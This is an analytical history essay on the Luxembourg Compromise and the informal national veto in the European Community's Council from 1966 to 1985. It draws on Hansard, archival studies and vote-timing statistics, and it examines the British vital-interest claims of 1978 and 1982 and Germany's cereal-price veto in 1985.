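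The agreed text was milder than the French original. The six called it "desirable" for the Commission to consult governments before making an especially important proposal, but added that this did not affect its right to make proposals. France had wanted foreign ambassadors to present their credentials to the president of the Council alone, but they would now present them to the presidents of the Council and the Commission together. France had also wanted the Commission to tell the Council about any approach from a foreign government. Instead, the two institutions had to inform each other. The Commission did have to stop publishing proposals before governments had received them, which was one of the French complaints about the package of March 1965.

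Even these points did not yet bind the Commission, because Article 162 of the treaty required the Council and the Commission to settle their working methods by common accord. The ministers could therefore only open a discussion. The Commission replied on 2 February that it was ready for consultations under that article.

The Commission lost little on paper but more politically. Governments had settled the Community's worst crisis without it, and de Gaulle still wanted Hallstein removed. Van Middelaar recounts that the German government refused to give him up in Luxembourg, but a new government in Bonn gave way later in 1966, and the Belgian Jean Rey replaced him in 1967.

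### Why each side could call it a success

De Gaulle (1966), in *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (21 February 1966)*, called the agreement "felicitous, salutary even". He was pleased that foreign ministers had reached it away from Brussels, and said the six had at last abandoned the myth that a body other than the states could organise their economies. He also said they had expressly acknowledged that each government must determine whether a joint action was compatible with its country's essential interests. The four points contain no such acknowledgement. De Gaulle was presenting the French reading as the common one, which was easy because the text did not say who would judge whether such interests were at stake. He had told his ministers more bluntly on 2 February, "Supranationalism has disappeared. France will remain sovereign."

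Werner measured success by whether the Community had survived. In his memoirs he describes exhausted ministers, relief, and something like the Community's rebirth. France had returned to the table and the treaty was legally intact. As the ministers left the town hall, Luns said there had been no winners or losers, which Werner found more credible because Luns had been one of the hardliners. Werner had chaired the talks and felt doubly involved because the result would carry his capital's name, so he was not a detached witness. But the German assessment of 31 January, written for official use, supports him on the main points. It lists four German demands as met, including no change to the treaty and no weakening of the Commission.

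Both sides could be satisfied because they wanted different assurances. The five needed to tell their parliaments that the treaty still stood, and they could. France needed the others to hesitate before outvoting it, and a recorded warning and the memory of the boycott might be enough to make them do so. Lahr saw the risk, writing that France had not said what it would do if it lost a vote and that the five had decided they could live with the uncertainty.

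## Use and effects of the informal veto, 1966–1981

For fifteen years after the Luxembourg meeting, governments mostly avoided outvoting a member that claimed a vital interest. The Council usually negotiated until nobody objected, even on matters that the treaty let a majority decide. Scholars accept this account but disagree about whether the habit crippled the Community or did little harm.

### Few votes and fewer formal claims

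The editorial *Not dead yet. Revisiting the ‘Luxembourg Veto’ and its Foundations* describes the veto as an informal commitment among a limited number of member states to support each other. By this account, a veto claim can succeed even if most governments reject the French reading of the 1966 text, as long as those who accept it can form a blocking minority.

In the usual account, governments seldom had to invoke the veto, because even a minor objection could keep the Council talking after it had a qualified majority.

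Estimates of how often governments made a formal claim differ widely. CVCE writes that member states "frequently" invoked the compromise to block majority decisions. Anthony Teasdale, in a 1993 article that Golub and Ovádek quote, estimated "perhaps only 10 times" in the 15 years after 1966. The two sources may be counting different things, since many objections succeeded without any mention of the compromise.

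Nobody can check either figure. Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, said in 1999 that neither the British government nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records of such claims (Hansard). Britain counted two claims of its own, in July 1978 and May 1982. In his answer of June 1982, Douglas Hurd could not separate formal from tacit uses, but he said that since June 1979 there had been "many occasions" when the Council put off a decision open to majority voting because one or more states opposed it (Hansard).

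The counts of actual votes compared by Golub and Ovádek also conflict. Jean De Ruyt, a former Belgian ambassador, put the number of majority decisions at between six and ten for 1966–74 and around 35 for 1974–79. He did not join the committee of national ambassadors in Brussels until 1982, so he cannot have been drawing on his own experience there. Jean-Louis Dewost, who had headed the Council's legal service, remembered a few isolated votes a year, rising to about ten in 1980. The Commission reported that majority voting had become standard practice by 1977, but a Council report that year noted only a slight increase.

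Even an exact count of votes would not show whether the majority rule worked, because governments may settle before a vote when they know one could be called. Golub and Ovádek compare counting votes to judging nuclear deterrence by the number of detonations. There might be only a handful of votes a year because majority voting had ended in 1966, or because governments took the threat of a vote seriously.

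### The veto as a reassurance to new members

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community on 1 January 1973. The British government presented the informal veto to the public as a safeguard, and the record of ministers' promises is unusually clear.

Edward Heath, the British prime minister, had to persuade a sceptical public to support joining the European Communities. In May 1971 a Conservative MP told the House of Commons that 59 per cent of British people opposed entry and 23 per cent favoured it. Heath had just spent about eleven hours in Paris with Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor. He reported that the two had agreed on unanimity "in practice" whenever a member's vital national interests were at stake (Hansard, 1971). He called this a clear assurance that joining would not erode essential national sovereignty. On 10 June he again told MPs that other members could not overrule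 a country's vital interests (Hansard, 1971, a separate volume).

The government repeated the assurance in its White Paper on membership that summer. When an MP later asked where it came from, Geoffrey Rippon, who had led the entry negotiations, cited the communiqué of January 1966 and the Council's practice since then. He quoted the first of the four points, the promise to look for a solution that all could accept, but left out the recorded disagreement (Hansard, 1972). Rippon fairly described how the Council behaved, but he presented the French reading of the text as if all six had agreed to it.

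Harold Wilson's Labour government, which took office in 1974, renegotiated the terms of membership and held a referendum in June 1975. It promised voters a broader veto than Heath, who had limited it to vital interests. In a leaflet to every voter, quoted in Civitas' *The 1975 Referendum* (2004), the government stated that the British minister "can veto any proposal for a new law or a new tax" if he considered it against British interests. Civitas, a British think tank, holds that this safeguard persuaded many doubters to vote for membership. That is plausible, though the leaflet proves only that ministers expected the argument to help.

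The evidence for Denmark and Ireland is indirect. Irish voters approved membership on 10 May 1972 by 83 per cent to 17, according to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. That margin suggests that most voters needed little reassurance about voting rules. After joining, the Irish government wanted to restrict the use of unanimity. In February 1974 its foreign minister, Garret FitzGerald, urged the Council not to demand unanimity where no vital interest was involved. The Danish government seemed to value the veto more. Over the same period it joined France in opposing suggestions that governments abstain more often once a clear majority had formed.

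Norway had negotiated alongside Britain, Denmark and Ireland and could have expected the same informal veto in the Council. Its voters rejected membership in autumn 1972, while Danish voters approved it, as nordics.info's *EEC referenda in Denmark and Norway, 1972* recounts. The prospect of an informal veto was therefore not enough to persuade a reluctant electorate.

The British government first applied for membership in 1961, before the Luxembourg Compromise existed and when majority voting was due to spread in 1966, so its wish to join did not depend on the veto. The veto did give Heath and Wilson an answer to the charge that foreigners would outvote Britain. It may also have helped with France, which had blocked Britain's first application. By endorsing unanimity on vital interests, Heath offered Pompidou support for France's interpretation of the 1966 compromise, and he told MPs that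 the talks had removed the suspicions between the two countries.

This is the closest historical case of an informal veto helping to bring states into a body that could decide by majority. It supports the modest claim that a government that already wants to join can use the veto to make membership easier to defend at home. But British ministers had promised their voters a veto that the treaty did not contain and that other members could withdraw.

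### The Paris summit of December 1974

By 1974 the nine governments agreed that the Council demanded unanimity too often. The Commission had complained about this for years. In June 1970 its president, Jean Rey, asked member governments to apply the treaty's voting rules more consistently, but France opposed giving up the compromise. In June 1974 the governments agreed to give their ambassadors in Brussels more flexible instructions to speed up decisions.

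Golub and Ovádek reconstruct the bargaining that followed from archives. All the delegations were willing to renounce an "abusive" use of the compromise, in the words of a French foreign ministry note from November, but they could not agree on the wording. France, surprisingly, drafted the first text and sought a gradual return to majority voting. Italy simply wanted to go back to the treaty. Some governments wanted a definition of a vital interest or a list of subjects on which nobody could insist on unanimity. Britain wanted the text to mention the Luxembourg Compromise or the idea of vital interests, but Germany would accept neither.

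The heads of government met in Paris on 9 and 10 December. In their communiqué they renounced the practice of making agreement on "all questions" depend on unanimous consent, whatever position each state took on the conclusions reached in Luxembourg. Britain got the mention of Luxembourg it wanted, but the wording let every government keep its existing view of those conclusions.

Wilson interpreted the summit communiqué as narrowly as he could when he spoke to Parliament. According to Hansard (1974), he said that no state would have to set aside important national interests because of a majority vote, and that the summit had only wanted to discourage vetoes on relatively minor matters. He said he had asked the other leaders whether they were giving up the veto on vital interests, and "They all said, 'No, of course not.'" Heath, by then leader of the opposition, disagreed and welcomed the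 renunciation of the Luxembourg agreement, which he said had always been "an agreement to differ", though he added that members kept the right to protect their national interests. Three years earlier, he had presented that right to the public as a clear assurance. Douglas Jay, a Labour opponent of membership, protested that Wilson's account did not match the communiqué and asked whether the government had renounced the agreement or not.

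Wilson was closer to the wording, because the renunciation covered only the habit of seeking unanimity on everything. He also had a domestic reason to play down any change, because his party was split and a referendum was coming. The 1966 text had left open who judges whether an interest is vital. Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, soon gave the British government's answer, writing in Hansard (1975) that each government would decide for itself which matters involved important national interests. That had been the French position in 1966. A week earlier, in another answer in Hansard (1975), he had conceded that members would no longer insist on unanimity on every question regardless of its importance.

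### The fisheries claim of July 1978

Britain soon relied on this position. The nine were negotiating a common fisheries policy, and John Silkin, the British minister of agriculture and fisheries, was holding out for better terms. When the fisheries ministers met on 24 and 25 July 1978, the German Presidency tried to move to qualified majority voting. Silkin told the Commons the next day that voting would have prejudiced Britain's stand on the common policy (Hansard, 1978). He opposed framework agreements on fishing with the Faroes, Sweden and Norway.

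Britain could not have blocked the agreements with its votes alone. It had 10 of the 58 votes in the enlarged Council, and a qualified majority needed about five sevenths of the total. But Silkin said that he could not accept a majority decision because Britain's fundamental national interest was affected. According to a later ministerial answer in Hansard, the Presidency "therefore did not push the issue to a vote", even though Germany, which held it in 1978, had defended majority voting in 1966.

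Silkin was protecting an interest in how fishing would be shared out within the Community, but the texts he blocked dealt with other countries. He used the veto on one decision to improve his position on another, much as France had used its legal veto in January 1962. The tactic still worked seven months later. Hansard (1979) records that in February 1979 Britain was withholding approval of agreements with Norway, Sweden, the Faroes, Spain and Canada until there was an overall settlement. The minister offered to accept the Canadian agreement if other governments showed some consideration on points that mattered to Britain.

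Fishing continued in the meantime. At the July meeting the ministers divided the Community's quotas off northern Norway and the Faroes and agreed in principle to extend the existing arrangements. In February they extended the arrangements for Norwegian, Swedish and Faroese vessels until the end of March. The veto therefore blocked the lasting agreements, but the Council could still adopt short-term measures, so a count of adopted laws would make it look fairly productive.

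### The evidence for paralysis

Most historians and political scientists believe that such restraint did far more damage than the few formal claims suggest. Teasdale argued that governments did not need to invoke the compromise, because a proposal that one of them disliked on ordinary policy grounds made no progress. By his account, hundreds of Commission proposals were "still-born" in this way. Moravcsik described the result as unanimity in practice even where the treaty authorised a majority. He thought the Paris communiqué changed little, partly because nearly all decisions legally required unanimity anyway and partly because British opposition alone could prevent a general shift. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory likewise describes a "veto culture" that marked the Community's decisions for two decades.

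Jonathan Golub, a political scientist at the University of Reading, has spent much of his career disputing this picture. He and Ovádek complain that many accounts cite no evidence and that others rest on officials' conflicting memories. Golub instead measures how long proposals took to pass. If any government could veto any proposal, those open to majority voting should have taken about as long as those that required unanimity. Proposals open to majority voting should have passed faster if a majority could credibly threaten to vote.

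### How fast directives passed

*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub 1999) applied this test to directives, which set a result that each state must achieve through its own laws. It left out regulations, which apply directly throughout the Community, because many were routine updates of farm prices and customs duties. The data covered 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995, plus 56 proposed earlier that the Council adopted in those years.

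The median wait for adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. The Council adopted about forty directives a year, and the backlog stayed level. Golub estimated that proposals made before 1979 took 74 per cent less time if they were open to majority voting than if they required unanimity. He concluded that the compromise had no significant lasting effect and that the Council was using majority voting widely.

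He conceded that the proposals might have passed even faster without the compromise, and that it might have stalled a few crucial ones, though he found it hard to identify any such cases. He noted that even Moravcsik's detailed history of the Community contained only a handful of cases in which a government successfully demanded unanimity where the treaty allowed a majority, and all of them concerned the farm policy of the late 1960s.

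Another objection is that only trivial matters were open to majority voting before the treaty reforms of the 1980s. Golub replied that this would also undercut the standard account, in which the compromise blocked serious business. He also cited an earlier ranking by Joseph Weiler and his colleagues of Community legislation from 1958 to 1981. It contained a sizeable number of very important proposals and showed no general decline in the most fundamental ones.

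A harder problem is that the two groups of directives dealt with different subjects. The treaty's drafters had required unanimity for matters they thought sensitive, such as taxation and the general harmonisation of national laws, and proposals on these might have moved slowly under any voting rule. Golub's model does not compare proposals within the same policy field. The short waits are therefore good evidence that the Council was not paralysed in the later 1970s, but weaker evidence that the threat of a vote sped up its decisions.

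### The proposals of 1973–76

Golub and Ovádek extended the inquiry to regulations and to decisions, which bind only their addressees, and used the Paris summit as a test. If the compromise had prevented majority voting and the governments renounced it at the summit, proposals subject to majority voting should have moved faster afterwards.

From 2,606 proposals made in the two years on either side of the summit, the study kept the 1,616 that rested directly on treaty articles, to leave out the more routine ones. It followed each until 1 January 1981. About 70 per cent were open to majority voting, which contradicts Moravcsik's statement that nearly all decisions required unanimity. Among directives, however, the share was only about 20 per cent, and any government could lawfully veto the rest. Some of the slowness later blamed on the Luxembourg Compromise must therefore have come from the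 treaty.

The two authors compared speeds using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here a proposal "survives" while waiting for adoption. At each point in time, the method looks at the proposals still waiting and estimates how much more often one kind gets adopted than another. Proposals still pending when observation ends count for as long as they were observed, because dropping them would make the Council look faster than it was.

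| Type of act | Proposals | Rise in adoption rate under the majority rule, before the summit | The same, after the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | 204 | About 400 per cent | 230 per cent |
| Regulations | 991 | 43 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Decisions | 421 | 58 per cent, only marginally significant | Not reported |

A rise of 400 per cent means that, at any given moment, a pending directive was about five times as likely to pass under the majority rule as under unanimity. With all three types pooled, the majority rule's advantage before the summit grew with time, from nearly 30 per cent after three weeks to 70 per cent after three months and 125 per cent after a year. This fits the idea that the possibility of a vote matters more as patience runs out.

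The figures in the last column use unanimity before the summit as the baseline. Compared with unanimity after the summit, the published estimates imply a rise of about 115 per cent for directives and 36 per cent for regulations. On either baseline, majority voting did not become more effective after Paris. Its advantage for directives may even have shrunk, although the change is not statistically significant at the usual level. The directive results also rest on only about 40 proposals, a fifth of 204.

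Golub and Ovádek infer that there was little to renounce in 1974 because the majority rule had worked all along. Their best supporting document is a Commission count from before the summit. The Commission found only five proposals open to majority voting that one or more governments were improperly blocking with veto threats, although it wanted stricter use of the treaty's voting rules and so had an incentive to find more. Its figure is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of stillborn proposals Teasdale describes, even though the count covered a single moment and Teasdale was writing about fifteen years.

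The finding that Paris changed nothing is less telling. On Wilson's reading, the governments had promised only to stop overusing unanimity and had kept the veto for vital interests. If that reading is right, there was no reason to expect a sharp break in the figures. The two authors also acknowledge that they cannot explain why both the member states and the Commission believed at the time that the informal veto was being abused. Nine governments are unlikely to have negotiated wording about a problem that did not exist.

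### Where a veto could hide

One explanation is that the veto had effects that the speed figures do not capture. The Commission may not have made proposals that it expected a government to block, and proposals that were never made are not counted in the average waiting time. Golub and Ovádek had expected the Commission to exploit the Paris communiqué by proposing more measures under the majority rule, but both the number and the share of such proposals fell. They suggest that the Commission may have given up after meeting resistance.

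Governments could also weaken a proposal before adopting it. A text that passes in two months looks like a success for majority voting, even if governments removed its most contested parts because one of them objected.

The Council could also change the voting rule for a proposal by basing it on a different treaty article. It did this regularly with tariffs on farm products. The Commission argued for Article 43, which allowed a majority vote, but the Council preferred Article 28, which almost always required unanimity. Golub and Ovádek traced 28 such proposals from 1973 to 1976. The Commission based 21 of them on Article 43, and the Council moved 19 of those to Article 28. The proportion was nearly the same before and after the summit.

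In these cases governments disputed what the treaty required, so nobody had to claim a vital interest and the cases would not appear in a count of invocations. The switch matters for the statistics because the two authors classified each proposal by the rule the Commission had proposed. A tariff measure that the Council adopted quickly under unanimity could therefore count as a quick adoption under the majority rule. Nineteen cases are too few to explain the result for hundreds of regulations, but the two authors looked closely at such switches only for farm tariffs, so nobody knows how common the practice was elsewhere.

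### Irish fish and Italian oranges

One of the 19 cases shows how hard it is to tell a veto from a compromise. On 14 April 1975 the Commission proposed to lower import duties temporarily on 31 products, most of them fish, because the Community was not producing enough of them. It based the proposal on Article 43. Ireland opposed the cuts on at least six fish products, and Italy opposed those on white beans and bitter oranges. Ireland had 3 of the Council's 58 votes, so the others could easily have outvoted it.

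On 16 May Klaus Meyer, the Commission's deputy secretary-general, sent his colleagues a hopeful memo. He thought the Paris communiqué would help the Commission keep Article 43. Ireland was in a minority of one and was moving towards a compromise, and Meyer concluded that the prospect of a vote had "served to expedite agreement".

The Council's archives give a less tidy story. The outcome on the disputed products was as follows.

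| Product | Duty proposed | Who objected, and what they did | Duty adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh salmon | 0% | Ireland, offered to compromise | 0% |
| Salted salmon | 4% | Ireland, offered to compromise | 4% |
| Crawfish tails | 10% | Ireland, offered to compromise | 10% |
| Shrimps and prawns | 10% | Ireland, later position unrecorded | 10% |
| Mackerel | 12% | Ireland, held firm | 15% |
| Herring | 8% | Ireland, held firm | 12% |
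| Canned salmon | 5% | Probably Ireland | Dropped from the proposal |
| White beans | 0% | Italy, willing to reconsider | 0% |
| Bitter oranges | 8% | Italy, held firm | Dropped from the proposal |

In every recorded case where a government held firm, it got a concession. The Commission itself withdrew oranges from a group of 23 products, despite Dutch and British objections, and the other 22 went through unchanged.

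Meyer was also wrong about the voting rule. The ambassadors recommended Article 28, and the Council adopted the measure on that basis on 16 June. Britain and France had wanted unanimity from the start, and the Netherlands gave way for the sake of a quick agreement. Ireland had supported Article 43 even though it was the country most likely to lose a vote.

Eight governments let Ireland keep higher duties on mackerel and herring, although the article the Commission had chosen would have let them overrule it. This suggests that the veto had force. But in the same negotiation Ireland gave up its objections to salmon and crawfish, which it need not have done if its veto was secure, so the possibility of a vote may also have mattered. Ireland seems to have conceded what mattered less to it, and the others seem to have made a small concession to avoid isolating it. Both sides thus roughly followed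 the first point of the 1966 statement, although the interests at stake were hardly "very important".

The whole negotiation took nine weeks. In a study of speed, it counts as a majority-rule proposal that passed quickly.

### The slowdown after 1979

The evidence for a broader informal veto is stronger at the end of the period, and some of it comes from Golub. His figures show that from 1979 the average wait for directives rose by 38 per cent under unanimity and by 362 per cent under the majority rule. Directives under the majority rule had taken 74 per cent less time than those under unanimity, but from 1979 they took only 13 per cent less.

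Golub calls this the "Thatcher effect". Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in May 1979 and threatened to obstruct Community business until Britain got back some of the money it paid into the budget. Golub attributes the slowdown to deeper disagreement among governments and still finds that majority voting helped a little. But if the other governments had been willing to outvote Britain, one stubborn government should have delayed majority decisions less than unanimous ones. Majority decisions were delayed more, which suggests that the others held back from outvoting Britain.

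The figures cannot prove that Thatcher caused the delay, because Golub's variable marks every proposal made from 1979 onwards. A recession that made several governments harder to please could have caused some of it. But Hurd's admission about deferred decisions covers almost exactly these years, and he was a member of Thatcher's government. The restraint lasted until May 1982, when the other governments outvoted Britain on farm prices.

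## Who decides what is vital: the British and German cases, 1982–1985

In May 1982 seven governments outvoted Britain on farm prices because they did not consider its claim of a vital interest proper. Three years later two of the seven, France and Ireland, helped Germany block a small cut in cereal prices. In each case the result depended on which governments were willing to withhold their votes to support another government's claim.

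### Britain's claim and the budget dispute

Farm policy took up about two-thirds of the Community's budget. Britain had a small farm sector, so it received little of this money and paid in far more than it got back. Under an agreement of 30 May 1980, the Community refunded much of the difference for two years. The governments were to find a longer-term solution by the end of 1981 but missed the deadline. Britain then refused to approve the farm prices for 1982–83 until the others settled the dispute over its budget contribution.

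Peter Walker, the British agriculture minister, argued that the two subjects belonged together. He told the Commons, in a statement printed in Hansard (1982), that all ten governments had agreed in November 1981 to deal with them in parallel. The new prices would also add about £120 million a year to Britain's budget costs. Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, told MPs in a debate on 26 May, printed in Hansard as *European Community*, that the Commission expected Britain's net contribution for 1982 to be £880 million before any refund.

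The prices themselves troubled the British government much less. The Conservative Research Department (1982) conceded in *The European Community*, a briefing note for the governing party, that the main substance of the price agreement was not objectionable. Walker estimated that the agreement would add a quarter of 1 per cent to retail prices over a full year. He still wanted smaller rises for milk and some cereals and better terms for lamb, but these were ordinary bargaining aims.

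By 11 May every government except Britain had withdrawn its reservations about the package, as Walker reported in Hansard (1982). The chair tried to take the decision by majority. Walker replied that very important national interests were involved, and the ministers went home without deciding anything. The day before, the foreign secretary's private secretary had passed on Walker's plea for action to stop the French and the Commission from getting round the British veto (*Pym PS letter to No.10*, 1982).

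### The vote of 18 May 1982

On 17 May the foreign ministers discussed a refund for 1982 alone. Pym rejected the Commission's proposal and put forward his own. The next day the Belgian Presidency, encouraged by the Commission, announced a vote on the farm prices. Walker protested that discussion had to continue until everyone agreed, and that the prices had a "direct and organic link" with the budget talks. Seven governments voted for the package anyway. Lord Peart, a former agriculture minister, told the Lords that they voted on each of its 62 clauses, while Britain, Denmark and Greece refused to take part (Hansard, 1982).

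Britain's mission to the Community reported to London that afternoon. UKREP Brussels' *Council of Ministers (Agriculture) 17/18 May* (1982), a telegram declassified in 2013, called the procedure "quite without precedent in the Agriculture Council" and warned of an acute crisis unless the foreign ministers settled the budget the following week. A shorter telegram, UKREP Brussels' *Agriculture Council* (1982), described "scenes of bitter recrimination".

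The seven governments that voted had exactly the 45 votes needed to pass a Commission proposal. The Council had 63 votes after Greece joined in 1981, and Deniau gives the weights as ten each for Britain, France, Germany and Italy, five each for Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands, three each for Denmark and Ireland, and two for Luxembourg. The three governments that refused to vote had 18, one short of a blocking minority, so Britain would have won if any one of the seven had joined them, even Luxembourg with its two votes.

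Denmark and Greece had already accepted the price package but refused to vote for it, presumably because they wanted to be able to use the veto themselves when they needed it. Walker pointed out that three of the four states that had joined since 1966 (all but Ireland) had protested, and that they had joined knowing how the Council worked.

Britain complied with the result. Walker told MPs that the regulations were lawful and that it would be illegal not to apply them. On 25 May his government accepted a basic refund of £490 million for 1982, compared with the £580 million it would have received on the principles used for the previous two years. Pym justified the lower figure by pointing out that the earlier refunds had turned out to be generous, but Britain had also just lost its ability to block the farm prices, which probably weakened its bargaining position.

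### Why France and Ireland refused

According to *Not dead yet*, France and Ireland declined to support Britain because its reason for blocking the decision had nothing to do with the decision's substance. Baroness Symons similarly said in a 1999 answer in Hansard that some member states had argued that a claim had to relate to the subject directly under discussion. Deniau quotes a statement by France and Italy in the minutes that the compromise had never been meant to let a member state "paralyse the normal functioning of the Community".

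The 1966 text contains no such test, and in 1978 Britain had successfully used fishing agreements with other countries as leverage over the common fisheries policy. The test is still sensible, because without it a government with a grievance could hold up any decision, however unrelated, until the others met its demands.

Some on Walker's own side were uneasy. Lord Soames, a Conservative former agriculture minister and European commissioner, told the Lords that a veto would have been proper if Britain had wanted no price rise at all and the others had insisted on 10 per cent. But if Britain was already prepared to bear £110 million of the £120 million cost, he did not think the unanimity rule was meant for the remaining £10 million. Lord Cledwyn, a Labour peer, was more sympathetic in a later debate (Hansard, 1982), but he too doubted that the package alone was bad enough to justify a veto.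 He thought the government needed the link to the budget for a complete case.

France's external relations minister also made a weaker argument, that the compromise must not apply to "implementing measures". This implied that the yearly price round merely carried out a policy already agreed. The argument is hard to reconcile with French policy in 1965 and 1966, when de Gaulle had feared majority votes on exactly this kind of farm decision. Soames said that governments had settled farm prices unanimously ever since.

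France had its own reasons to want the package adopted. Pym said the Commission's proposals included help for small milk producers, which mattered greatly to the French. In March, the French president had refused even to discuss a formula for refunding Britain. The principle France invoked matched its interests, so its vote does not show which mattered more.

### The readings recorded at Stuttgart

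Few governments wanted to abolish the veto. Even Gaston Thorn, the Commission's president and a key figure in the decision to vote, said afterwards that majority voting would not become automatic. Pym sought a clear commitment to it when the foreign ministers met on 20 June 1982. He told the Commons that two governments backed Britain's position without reservation and two more with minor qualifications (Hansard, 1982). The other five refused to endorse the principle, as they had in 1966.

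Pym did not name his supporters, but they must have been Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland, the only governments besides Britain that had not rejected the principle in 1966. With Britain they had 31 votes, more than the 19 needed to block a decision. So all five backed the principle a month after two of them had voted to override it. Pym still held that each government should judge its own interests, and said that Britain had never challenged another member's claim of a vital interest.

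The British government hoped to write the veto into a "European Act" that the German and Italian foreign ministers, Hans-Dietrich Genscher and Emilio Colombo, had proposed. The outcome was the Solemn Declaration on European Union, which the ten heads of government and their foreign ministers signed in Stuttgart on 19 June 1983. It was a political statement that did not change the treaty, and it called the treaty's decision-making procedures vitally important to the Community's capacity to act. The governments could not agree on when a vote should be postponed, so they recorded their different views in the minutes.

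| Governments | Votes | When the Council should put off a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Denmark | 13 | When a state considers that very important interests are at stake |
| Greece | 5 | When a state invokes an essential national interest in writing |
| France and Ireland | 13 | The same, but the interest must relate directly to the subject under discussion |
| Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | 32 | Never, where the treaty provides for a vote |

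In 1966 France had disagreed with the other five governments. Now there were at least three positions, and France no longer held its original one, which Britain and Denmark had adopted.

Britain, Denmark and Greece together had only 18 votes. If one of them claimed a vital interest, it needed France or Ireland to reach a blocking minority, unless one of the five opponents of the veto changed sides. So the French and Irish condition was the one that mattered in practice. A British minister who tried to trade agreement on farm prices for a budget refund could expect to lose again.

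### Germany's veto on cereal prices, June 1985

West Germany made the next major vital-interest claim, although it had rejected the veto in principle and helped outvote Britain in 1982. The Community was producing more grain than it could sell, and the Commission wanted to reduce the prices guaranteed to farmers. After talks failed in May 1985, the Commission drafted ten regulations to carry out a compromise that included a 1.8 per cent cut in common prices for cereals and rapeseed.

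Germany objected to the size of the cut. According to Hansard (1985), an opposition speaker said in the Commons in May that the German government would allow no more than 0.9 per cent. If he was right, the two sides were less than one percentage point apart.

Michael Jopling, Walker's successor, described the meeting of 11 and 12 June in a statement printed in Hansard (1985). When the Italian Presidency announced a vote, the German minister formally invoked the second paragraph of the Luxembourg Compromise, which sets out the French view. He said a very important national interest was involved and negotiations must continue until everyone agreed. Jopling then said that, given the German statement, he objected to a vote and would neither vote nor abstain. The ministers of Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland made similar statements.

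The Presidency went ahead anyway. Six governments refused to take part, and the regulations failed.

| Government | Votes | May 1982, farm prices | June 1985, cereal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | Voted for | Claimed a vital interest |
| Britain | 10 | Claimed a vital interest | Refused to vote |
| France | 10 | Voted for | Refused to vote |
| Italy | 10 | Voted for | Did not join the refusal |
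| Belgium | 5 | Voted for | Did not join the refusal |
| Netherlands | 5 | Voted for | Did not join the refusal |
| Greece | 5 | Refused to vote | Refused to vote |
| Denmark | 3 | Refused to vote | Refused to vote |
| Ireland | 3 | Voted for | Refused to vote |
| Luxembourg | 2 | Voted for | Did not join the refusal |
| Most votes available, with 45 needed | | 45 | 22 |

Britain wanted the price cut. Jopling told Parliament that he regretted the failure to agree on "sensible price arrangements" and called it a serious setback to making the farm policy more realistic. Yet he had helped to cause that failure for the benefit of Germany, which had refused Britain the same favour three years earlier. If Britain had simply been repaying Germany in kind, he would have voted to override its veto. Evidently his government cared more about keeping the veto available than about cheaper grain or retaliating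 against Germany.

The two votes are consistent for France and Ireland. Germany blocked the decision on cereal prices because it objected to the prices themselves, so its claim met the condition the two countries had recorded at Stuttgart.

### What the Commission did afterwards

The Council set prices for one marketing year at a time, so blocking a price decision did not automatically keep the old price in force. The new year began on 1 July for rapeseed and durum wheat and on 1 August for other cereals. If the Council had set no prices by then, somebody had to decide what the public agencies would pay farmers for their surplus.

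On 19 June 1985, a week after Germany vetoed a 1.8 per cent price cut, the Commission itself decided to manage the markets through "precautionary measures" until the Council reached a decision. Jopling explained in Hansard (1985) that these measures would broadly reduce the previous year's prices by the same 1.8 per cent.

With the ministers still deadlocked in July, the Commission said it would make the same reduction for other cereals from 1 August, as a written answer in Hansard (1985) records. It also adopted parts of the June compromise that softened the cut. It would let governments make an extra end-of-season payment for breadmaking wheat and rye, and it intended to shorten the wait before farmers were paid for grain sold into public storage. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2124/85* (1985) gives as its legal basis Articles 5 and 155 of the treaty, neither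 of which dealt with setting cereal prices. Article 5 required member states to help the Community carry out its tasks, and Article 155 charged the Commission with seeing that the treaty was applied.

Germany had therefore stopped the Council from adopting the cut, but the cut took effect anyway. The government could tell German farmers that it had never agreed to lower prices, which may have helped it politically at home. A veto fully protects the state that uses it only if nothing happens when the Council fails to decide.

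### Why no government could impose a veto alone

Once a minister had claimed a vital interest, the Presidency chose whether to call a vote, as Jopling confirmed in another answer in Hansard (1985). Other members could not force a vote until the Council changed its procedure in 1987. If the Presidency did not call a vote, as had happened on 11 May 1982, the claim succeeded and nobody else had to take a position.

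If the Council voted, a government claiming a vital interest needed allies to block the measure. Even Germany, with ten votes, needed nine more in 1985, which either Britain or France could have supplied. An ally only had to decline to vote, so its minister could support the text and still help block it.

The veto was in effect a promise by some governments to help one another form a blocking minority. *Not dead yet* calls their support "almost automatic", which seems right for Britain, Denmark and Greece. French and Irish support was conditional, and this decided the outcome in 1982. Roy Jenkins, a former president of the Commission, told the Commons the day after the vote that the compromise must apply to everybody or to nobody. In practice it applied to any government that could persuade enough others to support it, so the ministers whose votes would complete the blocking minority judged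 whether an interest was vital.

British politicians twice suggested that a government claiming a vital interest should have to justify the claim. In 1982 Soames proposed that it defend the claim in front of the other ministers. In June 1985 the foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, said he had discussed a similar idea with his counterparts, under which the claimant would justify itself "fully and formally" to the foreign ministers (Hansard, 1985). Such a requirement would have embarrassed a government with a weak case, but it would not have settled who could reject the claim.

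### Kleine's theory of the Presidency as a filter

Mareike Kleine, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has a theory of how governments deal with weak claims of vital interest. In *Informal Governance in the European Union* (2013), she argues that governments share an unwritten understanding that they may depart from the formal rules when a decision threatens one of them with disruptive conflict at home. A government facing such conflict might fail to apply the decision, and the quarrel could damage cooperation more generally. The others do better to give way, knowing they may need the same treatment later.

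Any government can say its voters are furious, and the others cannot easily check. Kleine thinks governments solve this by leaving the judgement to one of their number that has an interest in refusing the concession, rather than through penalties or investigations. The Presidency can play this role under certain circumstances. A government that loses something by accepting a claim will not accept it lightly, so the others have reason to believe the claims it does accept. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* summarises this role as ruling on whether demands for concessions are legitimate.

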